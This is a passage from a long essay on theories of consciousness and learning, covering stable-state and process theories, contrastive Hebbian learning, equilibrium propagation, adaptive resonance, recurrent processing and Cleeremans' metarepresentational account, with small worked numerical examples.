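Their case rests partly on experiments in which conscious and unconscious processing seem to differ in kind. They argue that if consciousness were only a by-product of unconscious processing, a model of the unconscious part would be complete, and these differences would have no explanation. In Marcel's experiment, for example, the masked word's effect differed from the seen word's in more than strength. In *Contrasts and dissociations suggest qualitative differences between conscious and unconscious processes*, a reply to Perruchet and Vinter, Wolters and Phaf (2003) suggest that conscious processes often correct or control the unwanted results of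 simple unconscious ones. That would give construction a purpose. But Mathis and Mozer's model also produces a difference in kind between seen and masked words through settling alone, so such a difference is not enough to show that construction is necessary.

Wolters and Phaf also thought the distinction between vehicle and process theories was unnecessary, because relaxation is a process that selects one state from many. O'Brien and Opie replied that a pattern of activity is a physical object regardless of what produces it, just as a neuron is an object even though biochemical processes keep it alive. Their reply seems right, since an experience can result from a process without being one.

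### Whether an experience can cause anything

The main reason O'Brien and Opie gave for refusing to add a condition like construction has to do with causes. People normally think that pain makes them pull a hand away, and that seeing a red light makes them brake. If so, an experience must be something distinct from the effects it brings about. They argue that process theories cannot allow this:

1. In a process theory, a representation is conscious because other parts of the brain have wide access to it.
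2. To say that they have wide access to it is to say that it is actually having wide effects on them.
3. The experience therefore consists of those effects.
4. Nothing causes itself.
5. The experience therefore does not cause the effects that people attribute to it.

O'Brien and Opie had drawn the same consequence earlier, in *Cognitive Science and Phenomenal Consciousness* (1997), where they say that process theories force one to accept that experience is made up of information-processing effects. Dennett welcomes this conclusion. He compares consciousness to fame, which consists in having widespread effects, and he holds that a person's reactions make up the felt quality of a pain. O'Brien and Opie admire his consistency but would rather give up process theories than the belief that experiences have effects.

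Step 4 is hard to dispute. Beebee (2017), in *Epiphenomenalism for functionalists*, says there are excellent grounds for denying that one thing can cause another unless the two are distinct. Step 2 is much weaker. A fire extinguisher on the wall is available even if no one ever uses it, because of where it hangs and how it works. Similarly, a representation could be available for speech because of its connections, before anyone speaks. O'Brien and Opie say it makes little sense to credit a representation with wide access unless it is having wide effects, but that comes close to restating step 2.

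Theorists who appeal to availability still face a related problem for functionalism in general. Functionalists hold that a mental state's type depends on the role it plays, not on what it is made of (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Functionalism*, 2004). If part of what makes a state a pain is that it causes groaning, then "pain causes groaning" is true by definition, whereas we would expect that a causal law could have been false. *Functionalism, mental causation, and the problem of metaphysically necessary effects* sets out this difficulty and criticises three attempts to solve it directly. So even if step 2 fails, a theory that defines experience by its typical effects must still explain how the link between experience and those effects can be causal.

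#### Construction comes before behaviour

Wolters and Phaf need not define the experience that way. In their theory, a network settles, a loop assembles the settled states, and then the person speaks or acts. If the experience is the assembling, it is distinct from the speech and happens before it, so it can be a cause of the speech. In the example of the sum, the silent "fourteen" helps produce the spoken "ten". The argument about causes therefore does not refute a theory of this form.

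O'Brien and Opie nevertheless grouped Wolters and Phaf with those who explain consciousness by wide access. Two of the four requirements do mention later effects, since constructions must be able to guide relaxation and make contact with memories. But the system only has to have these abilities and need not use them every time. Someone who pictures a blue banana and then immediately loses her train of thought has still pictured it, even if the image never guided anything.

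A smaller version of the objection remains. An experience cannot cause the assembly it consists of. If a tooth begins to hurt only when working memory takes up the signal from it, an unconscious signal must have caught the person's attention, whereas she would naturally say that the tooth caught her attention because it hurt. This is a real problem for the account, but a modest one, because the loops keep running and the pain, once it begins, can help to keep her attention on the tooth.

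A vehicle theorist might also object that how a pattern was produced seems irrelevant to what it causes. If an electrode produced in the loop exactly the pattern that construction normally produces, the pattern would have the same effects on speech. Similarly, sunburn hurts because the skin is damaged, and the same damage from a lamp would hurt just as much. The objection succeeds if an experience is the finished pattern, but not if it is the activity of assembling the pattern, because each stage of that activity affects the next. Wolters and Phaf describe experience as emerging "as a result of constructive processing", which suggests a finished product. They would have a better answer if they identified experience with the activity.

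#### An experiment on quick guesses

Researchers have tried to find out whether conscious states affect later processing. Mathis and Mozer discuss an experiment by Levy and Pashler in which people identified words that were hard to read. On some trials people had to make a quick guess, between 600 and 900 milliseconds, before giving a considered answer. Whether or not they guessed first, 97 per cent of their considered answers were correct. But the figure was 99 per cent after a correct guess and 93 per cent after a wrong one.

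The model behaved in much the same way when Mathis and Mozer forced it to settle after 20 cycles and then let it continue. It reached the right answer every time when the early state was correct, and 90 per cent of the time when the early state was wrong. Settling early can preserve a right answer before noise disturbs it, but it can also trap the network in a wrong one.

Mathis and Mozer admit that a third factor could explain the human result. For example, some words may have been easier to read, which would improve both guesses and considered answers. Even an experiment without this flaw would show only that a settled state has effects, not whether its felt quality contributes to them. Mathis and Mozer deliberately left out that stronger question.

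### What a settled state leaves out

The relaxation that turns a blurred 8 into a clean one also discards information about how much and in what way it was blurred. In *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States*, Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues (2023) use this loss to explain why experiences often seem too rich to remember fully or put into words. They measure richness by entropy, the average number of yes-or-no answers needed to identify a state. They measure ineffability by the information lost between the experience and a later stage, such as a memory or a spoken report.

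The four-unit network with the weights for pattern A gives a simple example. Suppose its units always update in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, and all sixteen starting patterns are equally likely. It takes four yes-or-no answers, or 4 bits, to identify the starting pattern, which fixes the network's whole trajectory, the series of patterns it passes through. Eight of the sixteen trajectories end in A and eight in its mirror image, so one answer is enough to identify the end. The other 3 bits are gone:

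H(trajectory) = H(attractor) + H(trajectory | attractor)

4 = 1 + 3

Here H is entropy, and the last term is the uncertainty about the trajectory that remains when only its attractor is known. Ji and colleagues prove the general result by noting that a trajectory determines its attractor, but several trajectories can lead to the same attractor, so the attractor always contains less information.

The argument also relies on an assumption from global workspace theory, that a representation has to last for roughly 100 milliseconds before working memory can pass it on to the rest of the brain. Speech and long-term memory would then receive only the attractor, so any details of the trajectory that were part of an experience would be lost by the time the person tries to describe or recall it.

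Ji and colleagues stay neutral on whether the experience corresponds to the whole trajectory, a passing state or the attractor. They show mathematically that the experience cannot be richer than the trajectory that determines it, but not that it is richer than the attractor. Although the trajectory contains more information than the attractor, the experience may not include that extra information.

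If an experience is identical to an attractor in working memory, nothing is lost between the experience and what working memory passes on, because they are the same state. On this view, the person never experienced the details of the trajectory. Some ineffability remains, because putting the experience into words loses information. The phrase "saw a fat cat" has 13 characters and, at 8 bits each, can carry at most 104 bits. It leaves out the cat's colour, size and pose, which the attractor might include. But this view rules out an experience that was richer, while it lasted, than what working memory retained.

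Many people believe they have such experiences. In George Sperling's 1960 experiments, people who briefly saw an array of letters could report only about four of them, although their sensory memory held information about the whole array for a moment. Some philosophers conclude that people experience more than working memory can hold. Others think that people experience only what working memory holds and that the impression of having seen every letter in detail is an illusion. If the first group is right, an experience cannot be an attractor in working memory.

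A state that is not an attractor in working memory could still be an attractor in another network. O'Brien and Opie do not confine experience to working memory, so they can say that networks for vision settle into a detailed stable state and a working-memory network then settles into a sparser one. The person would experience both states, and detail would be lost between them. Ji and colleagues describe attractors in sensory areas as well as longer-lasting ones in the prefrontal cortex. O'Brien and Opie could not accept that the trajectory itself is the experience, because most of its states have not settled.

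Wolters and Phaf have fewer options because they place experience in working memory. They could agree with those who think that people do not experience the unreported letters in detail. Or they could say that the visual loop briefly holds far more than anyone can report. The loop would then have to hold all the letters before the person has picked out any of them, and the experience would involve very little construction.

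## Learning that starts from a settled state

The silent "fourteen" helps a person finish a sum without changing any weight, but a settled state can also be the starting point for learning. In several models, relaxation and training alternate. The network settles, its weights change according to where it settled, and the new weights slightly alter how it settles on the next example.

### Settling with and without the answer

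One such method, contrastive Hebbian learning, began as a way to train Hopfield networks with graded activity levels without the faults of pure Hebbian learning, according to *Backpropagation at the Infinitesimal Inference Limit of Energy-Based Models* (2022). A purely Hebbian network strengthens whatever pattern it settles into, so a wrong answer becomes more likely next time.

Contrastive Hebbian learning avoids this by letting the network settle twice on each example. *A deep learning theory for neural networks grounded in physics* (2021) describes the procedure:

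1. In the free phase, the trainer fixes the input units at the values for one example and lets all the other units settle.
2. In the clamped phase, the trainer also fixes the output units at the correct answer, and the remaining units settle again.
3. Each weight then changes in proportion to the difference in co-activity, which is the product of the two units' levels in the clamped phase minus their product in the free phase.

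Δwᵢⱼ = η (sᵢ⁺sⱼ⁺ − sᵢ⁻sⱼ⁻)

Here η is the learning rate, the plus signs mark the clamped phase and the minus signs mark the free phase. Suppose an input unit stays at 0.5 in both phases, while a hidden unit settles at 0.6 in the free phase and 0.9 in the clamped phase. The product of the two activities is 0.30 in the free phase and 0.45 in the clamped phase. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight between the units rises by 0.1 × 0.15, or 0.015. If clamping the correct answer had instead lowered the hidden unit to 0.4, the clamped product would be 0.20 and the weight would fall by 0.01.

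The rule lowers the energy of the state the network settles into when the answer is supplied, and raises the energy of the state it settles into without the answer. *Brain-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2023), a survey of learning rules that brains might use, notes that the energy difference between the two states shrinks as learning proceeds. Once the network gives the right answer by itself, supplying the answer no longer changes the settled state, so the two products are equal and the weight does not change.

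The rule also keeps the weights symmetric if they start that way, because the product is the same in both directions. The network can therefore settle on the first example as well as on the last. Every step of its training depends on stable patterns, which Vinter and Perruchet expected only at the end of training.

A synapse in a brain would have trouble following the rule exactly, because the two products occur at different times. It could weaken by 0.030 after the free phase and strengthen by 0.045 after the clamped phase. But *Temporal Contrastive Learning through implicit non-equilibrium memory* (2023) points out that this requires a very small learning rate, since the useful difference can be much smaller than either change. The synapse could instead store the first product until the second is available. The article proposes avoiding a separate store by moving the network quickly from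 the free to the clamped state and slowly back, so that over a whole cycle the weight changes in proportion to the difference.

### A small nudge or a full correction

Most artificial networks learn by backpropagation, which calculates the error at the output and sends it backwards through the layers to work out how each weight should change. This requires a separate calculation that neurons may be unable to perform. *Equilibrium Propagation* (2016) describes how to get the same information by letting the network settle.

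Its free phase is the same as in contrastive Hebbian learning. In the second phase, the trainer pushes the output slightly toward the correct answer, rather than fixing it there, by adding a small multiple of the error to the network's energy. As the network settles again, the effect of the push spreads to the hidden units. To find how much each weight should change, the trainer divides the change in its product by the strength of the push and multiplies the result by the learning rate. For example, if a push of strength 0.01 raises a product from 0.3000 to 0.3015, the division gives 0.15, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the weight again rises by 0.015.

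The push has to be small because a large one could move the network into another basin of attraction. The difference between the two states would then be a poor guide to how a slight change in the weights would affect the error. *Equilibrium Propagation* reports that the method trained networks with up to three hidden layers to recognise handwritten digits. A later review, *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (2026), describes contrastive Hebbian learning as a special case of equilibrium propagation, and as equivalent to backpropagation under certain conditions, such as when the network has no hidden units.

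Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, think that imitating backpropagation is the wrong aim. They regard the tiny push as unnatural because it keeps activity from changing much before the weights do. In their alternative, *prospective configuration*, the network receives the full correct answer and settles into the pattern it should have produced. The weights then change to make that pattern easier to reach. Backpropagation changes the weights first, so that activity changes the next time.

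They illustrate the difference with a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. Suppose the sight of the river activates a single hidden unit, which predicts both the sound and the smell, and every weight and activity level is 1. The correct outputs are now 0 for the sound and 1 for the smell.

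Backpropagation traces the error in the sound back through the hidden unit. It lowers the weight from the hidden unit to the sound and leaves the weight from the hidden unit to the smell unchanged, because the smell was predicted correctly. But it also lowers the weight from the sight to the hidden unit. The smell prediction depends on that weight too, so the next day the bear would expect less salmon.

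In prospective configuration, the hidden unit settles before any weight changes. Song and colleagues compare their network to a machine with springs. In this example, the sight pulls the hidden unit towards 1, the missing sound towards 0 and the smell towards 1. If the springs are equally strong, the unit settles at the average, 2/3. This would predict too little smell, so the weight from the hidden unit to the smell rises, which partly makes up for the weaker link from the sight. With a learning rate of 0.3, one step lowers the expected sound from 1 to 0.78 and the expected smell only to 0.96. A backpropagation step that lowered the sound by the same amount would lower the smell to 0.88.

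In simulations, this reduction in side effects helped more in deeper networks. A 15-layer network learned to classify images faster with prospective configuration than with backpropagation, even when Song and colleagues gave each method its best learning rate. They also report that prospective configuration reproduces results from human and rat experiments on movement, fear and reward that backpropagation does not. These results make it a serious candidate for how brains learn, but a model can reproduce behaviour without sharing the brain's mechanism.

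Not all such models need separate phases. *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* describes a model of the cortex that learns continuously and can use either a slight or a strong push towards the answer.

None of these theories of learning makes a claim about experience. If O'Brien and Opie are right, a brain that used contrastive Hebbian learning would have two experiences for each example, one from its own guess and one from the corrected state. But the learning rule uses only the activity levels, so it would give the same 0.015 whether the network had two experiences or none.

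### Resonance and the stability of memory

The neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg's theory of learning does include a claim about experience. *The resonant brain* (Grossberg, 2019) starts from what he calls the stability–plasticity dilemma, which is that a brain has to learn quickly without erasing what it already knows. The four-unit network had this problem on a small scale when learning B weakened its memory of A.

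His solution, adaptive resonance theory, uses two groups of neurons connected in both directions. One group responds to features of the input, such as edges or colours, and the other represents learned categories. The features activate a category, which sends back an expectation of which features should be present. If the expectation matches the input well enough, the two groups excite each other, and their activity grows stronger, synchronises and lasts longer. Grossberg calls this state a resonance, and it can trigger learning in the connections in both directions. If the match is too poor, the network resets by shutting off the active category and searching for another.

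A threshold called vigilance determines how good the match must be. Suppose the input (1, 1, 0, 1) activates a category whose stored pattern is (1, 1, 0, 0). The input has three active features and the stored pattern includes two of them, so the match is 2/3.

| Match threshold | Result | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | The match is good enough, so the network resonates. | The weights move towards the shared features, (1, 1, 0, 0). |
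| 0.8 | The match is too poor, so the network resets and searches. | The rejected category does not change. |

With the lower threshold, the network suppresses the fourth feature as irrelevant, which prevents each new example from overwriting the category. With the higher threshold, the network searches for a better category and, if no stored one fits, can assign an unused one to (1, 1, 0, 1). Raising the threshold therefore makes categories narrower. *Acetylcholine Neuromodulation in Normal and Abnormal Learning and Memory*, another statement of the theory, connects vigilance with acetylcholine, a chemical that alters how readily neurons respond.

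Resonance can occur at any stage of training. An unused category has no fixed expectations, so it can resonate with a new input on the first exposure. A category whose weights already equal the shared features can also resonate, without any further change to its weights. In the example with the lower threshold, this would happen if the weights for (1, 1, 0, 0) were already complete. If resonance underlies experience, experience can accompany hearing a foreign word for the first time or the thousandth time.

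A resonance differs somewhat from O'Brien and Opie's stable pattern because it requires mutual excitation. A network that only passes signals forward might hold a steady pattern while its input lasts, but it could not resonate. Grossberg also describes neurons as synchronised and more active for longer, rather than as firing at a constant rate. In both theories, a conscious state lasts longer than the passing activity that leads to it.

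### Which resonances are conscious

Grossberg claims that "all conscious states are resonant states", but he does not think resonance is sufficient for experience.

Grossberg gives two examples of unconscious resonances. One links the parietal and prefrontal cortex and helps open "gates" in the basal ganglia, deep in the brain, so that a suitable thought or action can go ahead. The other links the hippocampus with the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. It stabilises what an animal learns about space through place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular location, and grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations. He classes both resonances as unconscious because neither contains feature detectors driven by the external senses, such as sight and hearing, or by the internal senses that support emotion.

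Grossberg also thinks that some brain processes cannot resonate. Expecting a yellow ball in a certain place helps a person recognise it faster, because the expectation excites the matching features. But the systems that control movement often use inhibitory matching, and they learn from mismatches to adjust to a changing body. Inhibitory matching lacks the mutual excitation that resonance requires, so in his theory it does not produce experience.

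The exclusions fit common opinion, since people see the street they are walking along but do not seem to feel their grid cells at work. They also weaken any attempt to explain experience by learning. On Grossberg's own account, the resonance in the hippocampus lasts and stabilises memories but remains unconscious, so a state can resonate and support learning without being an experience. It is also unclear why sensory detectors make the difference. They cannot do so alone, because Marcel's masked words presumably activated such detectors without being seen. Grossberg can answer that experience needs both the detectors and the resonance, but that does not explain why the combination should feel like anything.

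Even within vision, he separates the resonance most involved in learning from the one that supports seeing. A resonance between features and categories lets a person learn and recognise what an object is. Conscious seeing depends on another resonance, between a representation of the object's surface in the visual cortex and a pattern of spatial attention that fits its shape.

Grossberg explains this second resonance in evolutionary terms. The retina has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and blood vessels cross the light's path, so even the image of a simple line has gaps, which later stages of vision fill in. An animal that reached for the line using the retina's own signals might miss, so Grossberg proposes that a conscious state marks the stage at which the surface is complete and stable enough to guide action. This gives him a reason to deny that people experience the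 retina's activity, a possibility that O'Brien and Opie's theory has trouble ruling out. But a brain could mark its best information with any distinctive signal, and the explanation does not show why this one should be felt. *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Consciousness and the Intermediate Level Fallacy* likewise argues that several theories, including those that appeal to adaptive resonance, propose something between the brain and experience without showing why it should lead to experience.

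### Recurrent processing and synaptic change

The neuroscientist Victor Lamme connected experience with learning more directly. In *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness* (2006), he distinguishes two stages in vision. In the first, the feedforward sweep, signals pass through the visual areas, taking about 10 milliseconds at each level and reaching the whole brain in 100 to 150 milliseconds. Neurons can already respond to colours, shapes and even faces during this sweep, but Lamme thinks that it produces no experience on its own. In his view, experience begins with the second stage, recurrent processing, in which higher and lower areas exchange signals.

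He then argues that recurrent processing also causes learning:

1. Synapses change when the neurons on both sides are active together, as Hebb proposed.
2. Recurrent processing keeps both neurons active together, whereas the feedforward sweep does not.
3. Only recurrent processing therefore has a lasting effect on the brain.
4. Recurrent processing is the neural basis of experience.
5. So "we need consciousness to learn".

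Step 2 is too strong, because recurrent processing is not the only thing that can cause learning. Many synapses grow stronger when the sending neuron fires a few milliseconds before the receiving one, and the feedforward sweep produces that order. Recurrent processing is plausibly better at causing learning, though. A single pairing of spikes rarely has a lasting effect, and recurrent activity goes on for longer, so it gives the synapses more pairings. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* likewise finds that recurrent processing in people adds persistent rather than transient activity.

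Step 4 is even more controversial. *Is recurrent processing necessary and/or sufficient for consciousness?* (2010) replies that people may consciously grasp the gist of a scene through the feedforward sweep alone, and that recurrent processing also occurs for objects people cannot see. Lamme's theory also does not require the exchange of signals to settle, so even if it were right, experiences would not have to be stable states.

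#### The evidence from NMDA receptors

Lamme's most specific evidence concerns the NMDA receptor, a molecule that lets current into a neuron mainly when the neuron is both already active and receiving a signal from another neuron. This makes the receptor well suited to detecting the joint activity that Hebb described, and many forms of synaptic change depend on it. If recurrent processing also depends on it, experience and learning might share a mechanism.

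*The impact of conscious vision on the brain* cites several findings that support this idea. In monkeys, a drug that blocks NMDA receptors weakened the late signals in the primary visual cortex that distinguish a figure from its background. In people, ketamine, an anaesthetic that also blocks these receptors, made it harder to separate a figure from its background. Ketamine also affected the learning of Mooney figures, stark black-and-white pictures that look meaningless until one has seen the original photograph. Normally, after a person sees the photograph, the brain's response to the picture comes to resemble its response to the photograph. Ketamine disrupted this change in the primary visual cortex but not in higher areas, as one would expect if it interfered with feedback from those areas.

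Other evidence does not involve drugs. Horizontal connections within visual areas help group the parts of an object. They also take part in long-term changes, and new ones grow quickly after a prolonged loss of input. Feedback connections help reorganise the visual areas as people learn to recognise an object.

More recently, Noorman, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *A causal role of the NMDA receptor in recurrent processing*, gave volunteers either memantine, another drug that blocks NMDA receptors, or a placebo, without telling them which. The volunteers looked for a Kanizsa triangle, an illusory shape that seems to lie over three disks with wedges cut out. Since the illusion depends on feedback, the researchers measured how accurately a computer could classify scalp recordings by whether the illusion was present. They expected memantine to reduce this accuracy, but it increased it in a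 group of 29 people and again in a group of 27. The volunteers' own ability to detect the triangle did not change.

Memantine and ketamine differ in which NMDA receptors they block and which other receptors they act on, so the result does not refute the earlier ones. It supports a connection between NMDA receptors and feedback. But it also shows that blocking the receptors does not always weaken the signs of recurrent processing, and that those signs can grow clearer without any measured change in what people perceive. Noorman and colleagues also looked for a difference in learning during their sessions and found none.

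Even consistent results with these drugs wouldn't show that the experience causes the learning, or that the learning makes the activity an experience. If the same receptor supports both recurrent signals and synaptic change, a drug that blocks it may disturb both.

#### A definition and a possible test

Lamme is willing to *define* consciousness as recurrent processing, and hopes this will prove as useful as the definition of metal that includes sodium. The definition allows him to attribute experience to people who deny having seen something, if their visual areas show recurrent activity. *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement* objects that the recurrent activity would then be the only evidence of the experience, so it is unclear how anyone could test the theory.

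He did suggest a test. The colour people see depends on the surroundings as well as the wavelength of the light, so a white shirt looks white both at noon and under a lamp. If recurrent processing brings both experience and learning, people should learn about colours rather than wavelengths, even when they cannot report what they have learned. Confirming this prediction would be weak evidence for experience. Lamme (2020), in *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing*, says that experiments disagree about whether the brain corrects for lighting even when people report seeing nothing. If it does, unconscious processing could produce the same result. There he draws the line between conscious and unconscious vision at perceptual organisation, such as separating figures from their background, and does not use the argument from synaptic change.

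In the earlier work, Lamme had also proposed that the learning triggered by conscious processing gradually makes consciousness unnecessary. When a visual problem comes up often, the brain builds dedicated connections that later solve it quickly and unconsciously. Experience would then be greatest during training and fade afterwards, which reverses the timing that Vinter and Perruchet thought O'Brien and Opie were committed to. The proposal seems right for the steps of a task, as when a fluent reader no longer notices separate letters, but it fits the result less well, because the reader still sees the word. Lamme calls the link between consciousness and learning controversial, since many experiments report perceptual learning without awareness, and researchers dispute whether the people in them lack the experience or only the ability to report it.

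The view that learning turns a settled state into an experience also has a problem with timing. In contrastive Hebbian learning, the weights change only after the network has settled, and in a brain a lasting change can take hours. But a person sees a flash without waiting for a synapse to store a lasting trace of it. A defender of the view could reply that the experience depends only on the start of the change, which might come while the state still lasts. However, the same pattern of activity could occur in a network whose synapses had nothing left to learn. To deny that this network had the experience, the defender would need a reason that does not assume the link with learning.

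## Experience as a learned description of one's own states

Axel Cleeremans, a psychologist in Brussels, connects experience with learning in a way that avoids this problem of timing. In his view, a flash of light becomes conscious because the brain has spent years learning to represent its own states and represents the state the flash produces while that state lasts, rather than through the synaptic changes the flash causes.

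Cleeremans reached this view in stages. In their 1999 commentary on O'Brien and Opie, he and Luis Jiménez accepted that activity might have to be stable to become conscious, but denied that stability is enough. O'Brien and Opie had said that people experience a great deal without attending to it. Cleeremans and Jiménez objected that a vehicle theory of consciousness then needs a process theory of attention. They argued that stability cannot provide "access to knowledge as knowledge", which people need for abstract thought and deliberate learning, and which is probably distinctive of humans. Cleeremans later made a related kind of access a condition for all experience. That is a much stronger claim, since an animal that cannot think abstractly may still feel pain.

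### A second network that observes the first

A network that Geoffrey Hinton described in 1986 shows what Cleeremans thinks is missing. It learned the relationships in two families, one English and one Italian, so that the inputs "Maria" and "wife" produced "Roberto". Each person had a separate input unit, and nothing in the input marked anyone's nationality. Yet after training, some hidden units responded differently to the Italians and the English. The network could use this information to find Maria's husband but not for anything else, such as sorting the people by nationality. The philosopher Andy Clark and the psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith described such knowledge as in the network but not for the network.

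*Consciousness and metarepresentation* (Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali, 2007) proposes adding a second network that takes the first network's internal states as input. Once the second network has learned something about those states, the system has metarepresentations, or representations of its own representations. *Consciousness* (Cleeremans, 2008) develops this into the radical plasticity thesis, that experience occurs if and only if a system has learned about its own representations of the world. Cleeremans contrasts a person who sees a patch of red with a camera that records it. The camera cannot represent its own states, and the colour does not matter to it. He at first treated this second point as a proviso, but by 2011 the thesis also required that a system's representations have acquired value for the system.

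According to Cleeremans, a state is fit for such a description only if it reaches a certain quality, which has three components. A representation is strong if it involves many active units, stable if it lasts, and distinctive if it overlaps little with others. In the four-unit network, for instance, pattern A agrees with pattern B at two units and with its own mirror image at none, so it is more distinct from its mirror image. Learning raises quality by making attractors deeper, wider and easier to tell apart.

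In *Connecting Conscious and Unconscious Processing*, Cleeremans (2014) attributes unconscious influences to the connection weights, as O'Brien and Opie do, but he also allows for unconscious patterns of activity. Some of these patterns are too weak to describe, and others are strong and stable but have no metarepresentation. On this view, the same stable pattern could be an experience in one brain but not in another, which O'Brien and Opie cannot accept.

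### Learning to copy and learning to bet

In the first simulation by Cleeremans and colleagues, a network with 20 input units, 5 hidden units and 10 output units learned to name the digits from their shapes. After each digit, a second network received the levels of the hidden units and had to reproduce the levels of all 35 units in the first. Training consisted of 1,000 passes through the ten digits. The first network learned faster initially, but after 50 to 100 passes the second had reduced its error by a larger proportion. The first still had about 40 per cent of its original error at that stage.

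Cleeremans and colleagues conclude that a system can start to describe its states once they are stable enough, even before it has mastered the task. But neither network relaxes, so "stable" here has Vinter and Perruchet's meaning. The stability that counts towards quality is instead how long a pattern lasts on a single occasion.

In a second simulation, the observing network bet on whether the first network's answers were correct. The first network had 7 input units, which received digits as they appear on a digital watch, and 100 hidden units. These hidden units fed another 100 in the observing network, which had two outputs, one for a high bet and one for a low bet. It was trained to bet high when the first network had named the digit correctly and low when it had not. Both networks learned at the same time, for 200 passes.

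The success of the bets followed a U-shaped curve. At the start, the first network was nearly always wrong, and the second soon learned to bet low. The success of its bets then fell to the chance level of 50 per cent at about the fortieth pass, before rising along with the first network's accuracy. In 2011 Cleeremans compared the low point to acting on unconscious knowledge, because the first network was already naming digits well above its chance level of 10 per cent while the bets were no better than guesses. He took the later rise to represent a shift to conscious processing.

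This claims more than the curve shows. Always betting low succeeds on 90 per cent of trials when the first network is right 10 per cent of the time, but on only 50 per cent when it is right half the time. Beyond that point, always betting high succeeds more often, reaching 100 per cent once the first network makes no mistakes. A bettor who knew only the first network's overall success rate, and could not tell a right answer from a wrong one, would therefore produce the same U. Another version of the second network, with a learning rate a million times smaller, also produced a weaker U. Showing that the second network had learned about particular states would require comparing its bets on right and wrong answers at the same stage of training.

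### Bets by people and by networks

Bets interest psychologists because they may reveal what people know without requiring them to describe it. In 2007 Navindra Persaud and colleagues asked people to bet on their answers in several tasks. One participant was GY, a patient with blindsight, who can sometimes locate things in the blind part of his visual field without being aware of seeing them. When the stimuli were faint, he located them better than chance but failed to bet high on his correct answers.

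In *Know thyself*, Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010) modelled this result with 15 networks. The first part of each network learned to reproduce its input and to indicate where a stimulus was. Fixed connections then computed the difference between each input unit and its matching output unit, so an input of 1 and an output of 0.6 gave a difference of 0.4. The second part learned to bet based on all these differences. To imitate faint stimuli, Pasquali and colleagues added noise to patterns that the networks had already learned.

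They reported the percentage of right answers and the percentage of good bets, meaning high bets on right answers or low bets on wrong ones. The last two rows of the table follow from their figures by arithmetic.

| Measure | Clear patterns | Noisy patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80% | 78.5% |
| Good bets | 66% | 48.5% |
| High bets after right answers | 63% | 37% |
| High bets after wrong answers | 23% | 9% |

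On noisy patterns, the networks bet high four times as often after right answers as after wrong ones. Their bets therefore reflected their accuracy, although Pasquali and colleagues describe them as being at chance. The networks scored below 50 per cent because they rarely bet high. A network that always bet high would have made good bets on 78.5 per cent of the trials. The measure therefore has a weakness, because a person who bets badly may be cautious rather than unaware.

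Their second model dealt with artificial grammars. People who memorise strings of letters that follow hidden rules can later tell new strings that obey the rules from strings that break them, though they often bet poorly on their answers. Pasquali and colleagues first trained the betting part on random patterns, then reset the first part but kept what the betting part had learned. After brief training on the grammar, the networks classified 71.8 per cent of strings correctly and made good bets on 56 per cent. After longer training, which represented telling people the rules, they classified 98 per cent correctly and bet better. But Persaud's team had kept people's accuracy the same in both conditions by showing the strings more briefly. The simulation did not keep accuracy the same, so the better bets could simply reflect better classification.

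The third model learned to choose cards from decks with different chances of reward and penalty. Its betting part received the first part's hidden pattern directly and learned alongside it, as in the digits simulation. The model also reproduced a finding that people bet better when an experimenter asks them to reflect on their choices.

These models show that a system with quite simple machinery can learn to judge its own accuracy, and the grammar model shows that it can apply this ability to new material. They provide much less evidence about experience. Pasquali and colleagues say they are not offering "sufficient or even necessary conditions for awareness". Confidence and experience also do not always occur together in ordinary life. Someone who sees a grey shape in fog would bet very little on what it is, but still sees the grey clearly. Someone else may be certain that she knows an actor's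 name before it comes to mind.

### Three loops and the value of experience

In 2020, Cleeremans, Achoui and colleagues expanded the thesis into the self-organizing metarepresentational account in *Learning to be conscious*. They assume that neural activity is unconscious in itself. If so, no intrinsic property of a pattern of activity, including its stability, could make it an experience.

On their account, the brain learns to describe its states by making predictions in three connected loops. In the inner loop, it predicts how activity in one area will affect another. In the second, it predicts what its actions will do to the world, and in the third, how other people will behave. Since nobody can observe another person's mental states, a child has to build models of them, and these models help her build a model of herself.

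Cleeremans and colleagues illustrate the inner loop with three neurons. If neuron A makes neuron B fire, B's activity indicates A's, but the information that A drives B exists only in the connection between them. A third neuron, C, could signal the link and make it available to other parts of the brain. They suggest that many such descriptions, built on top of one another, might produce a global workspace like the one Baars proposed.

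The example shows how information could move from weights into activity. But brains contain many neurons that respond when two others are active together, and few people would say that each of them helps create an experience. The account therefore has to specify which descriptions contribute to experience. Cleeremans and colleagues leave open whether the describing system must be causally independent of the one it describes, and they admit that there is little direct evidence that the brain learns about itself.

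More recent work focuses on what it means for a system to care. Moncoucy, Dołȩga and colleagues (2025), in *The value of consciousness*, point out that evolution gives all organisms reasons for their behaviour, but some also act for reasons of their own, even at the risk of their lives. They argue that for these organisms experience is valuable in itself. A letter by Dołȩga, Mentec and Cleeremans (2025) in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* also covers learning, metarepresentation and preferences.

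The idea that experience has intrinsic value helps to explain why a mountaineer might risk death for a view. It is harder to reconcile with the claim that a state becomes conscious partly because the system cares about it, since an experience must presumably exist before it can be valuable in itself. Cleeremans could reply that the brain first assigns value to unconscious states and that the experience itself gains value only later, but he would then need to explain how the first kind of value becomes the second.

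### When experience begins and when it fades

If experience depends on what a brain has learned about itself, experience should change as learning proceeds. Cleeremans distinguishes three stages in acquiring a skill. At first, the representations are too weak for a person to control, although they already influence behaviour a little. Later they are strong enough to need control, and people are most aware of them then. With long practice they become automatic and normally need no supervision.

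Cleeremans sketches this as a graph in which availability to experience is the sum of how much a representation influences behaviour and how well the person can control it. If we invent values of 1, 5 and 9 for influence at the three stages, and 1, 8 and 2 for control, the sums are 2, 13 and 11, so availability peaks at the middle stage and then declines somewhat, but does not vanish. For example, a person who walks without thinking about it becomes aware of her steps when she stumbles.

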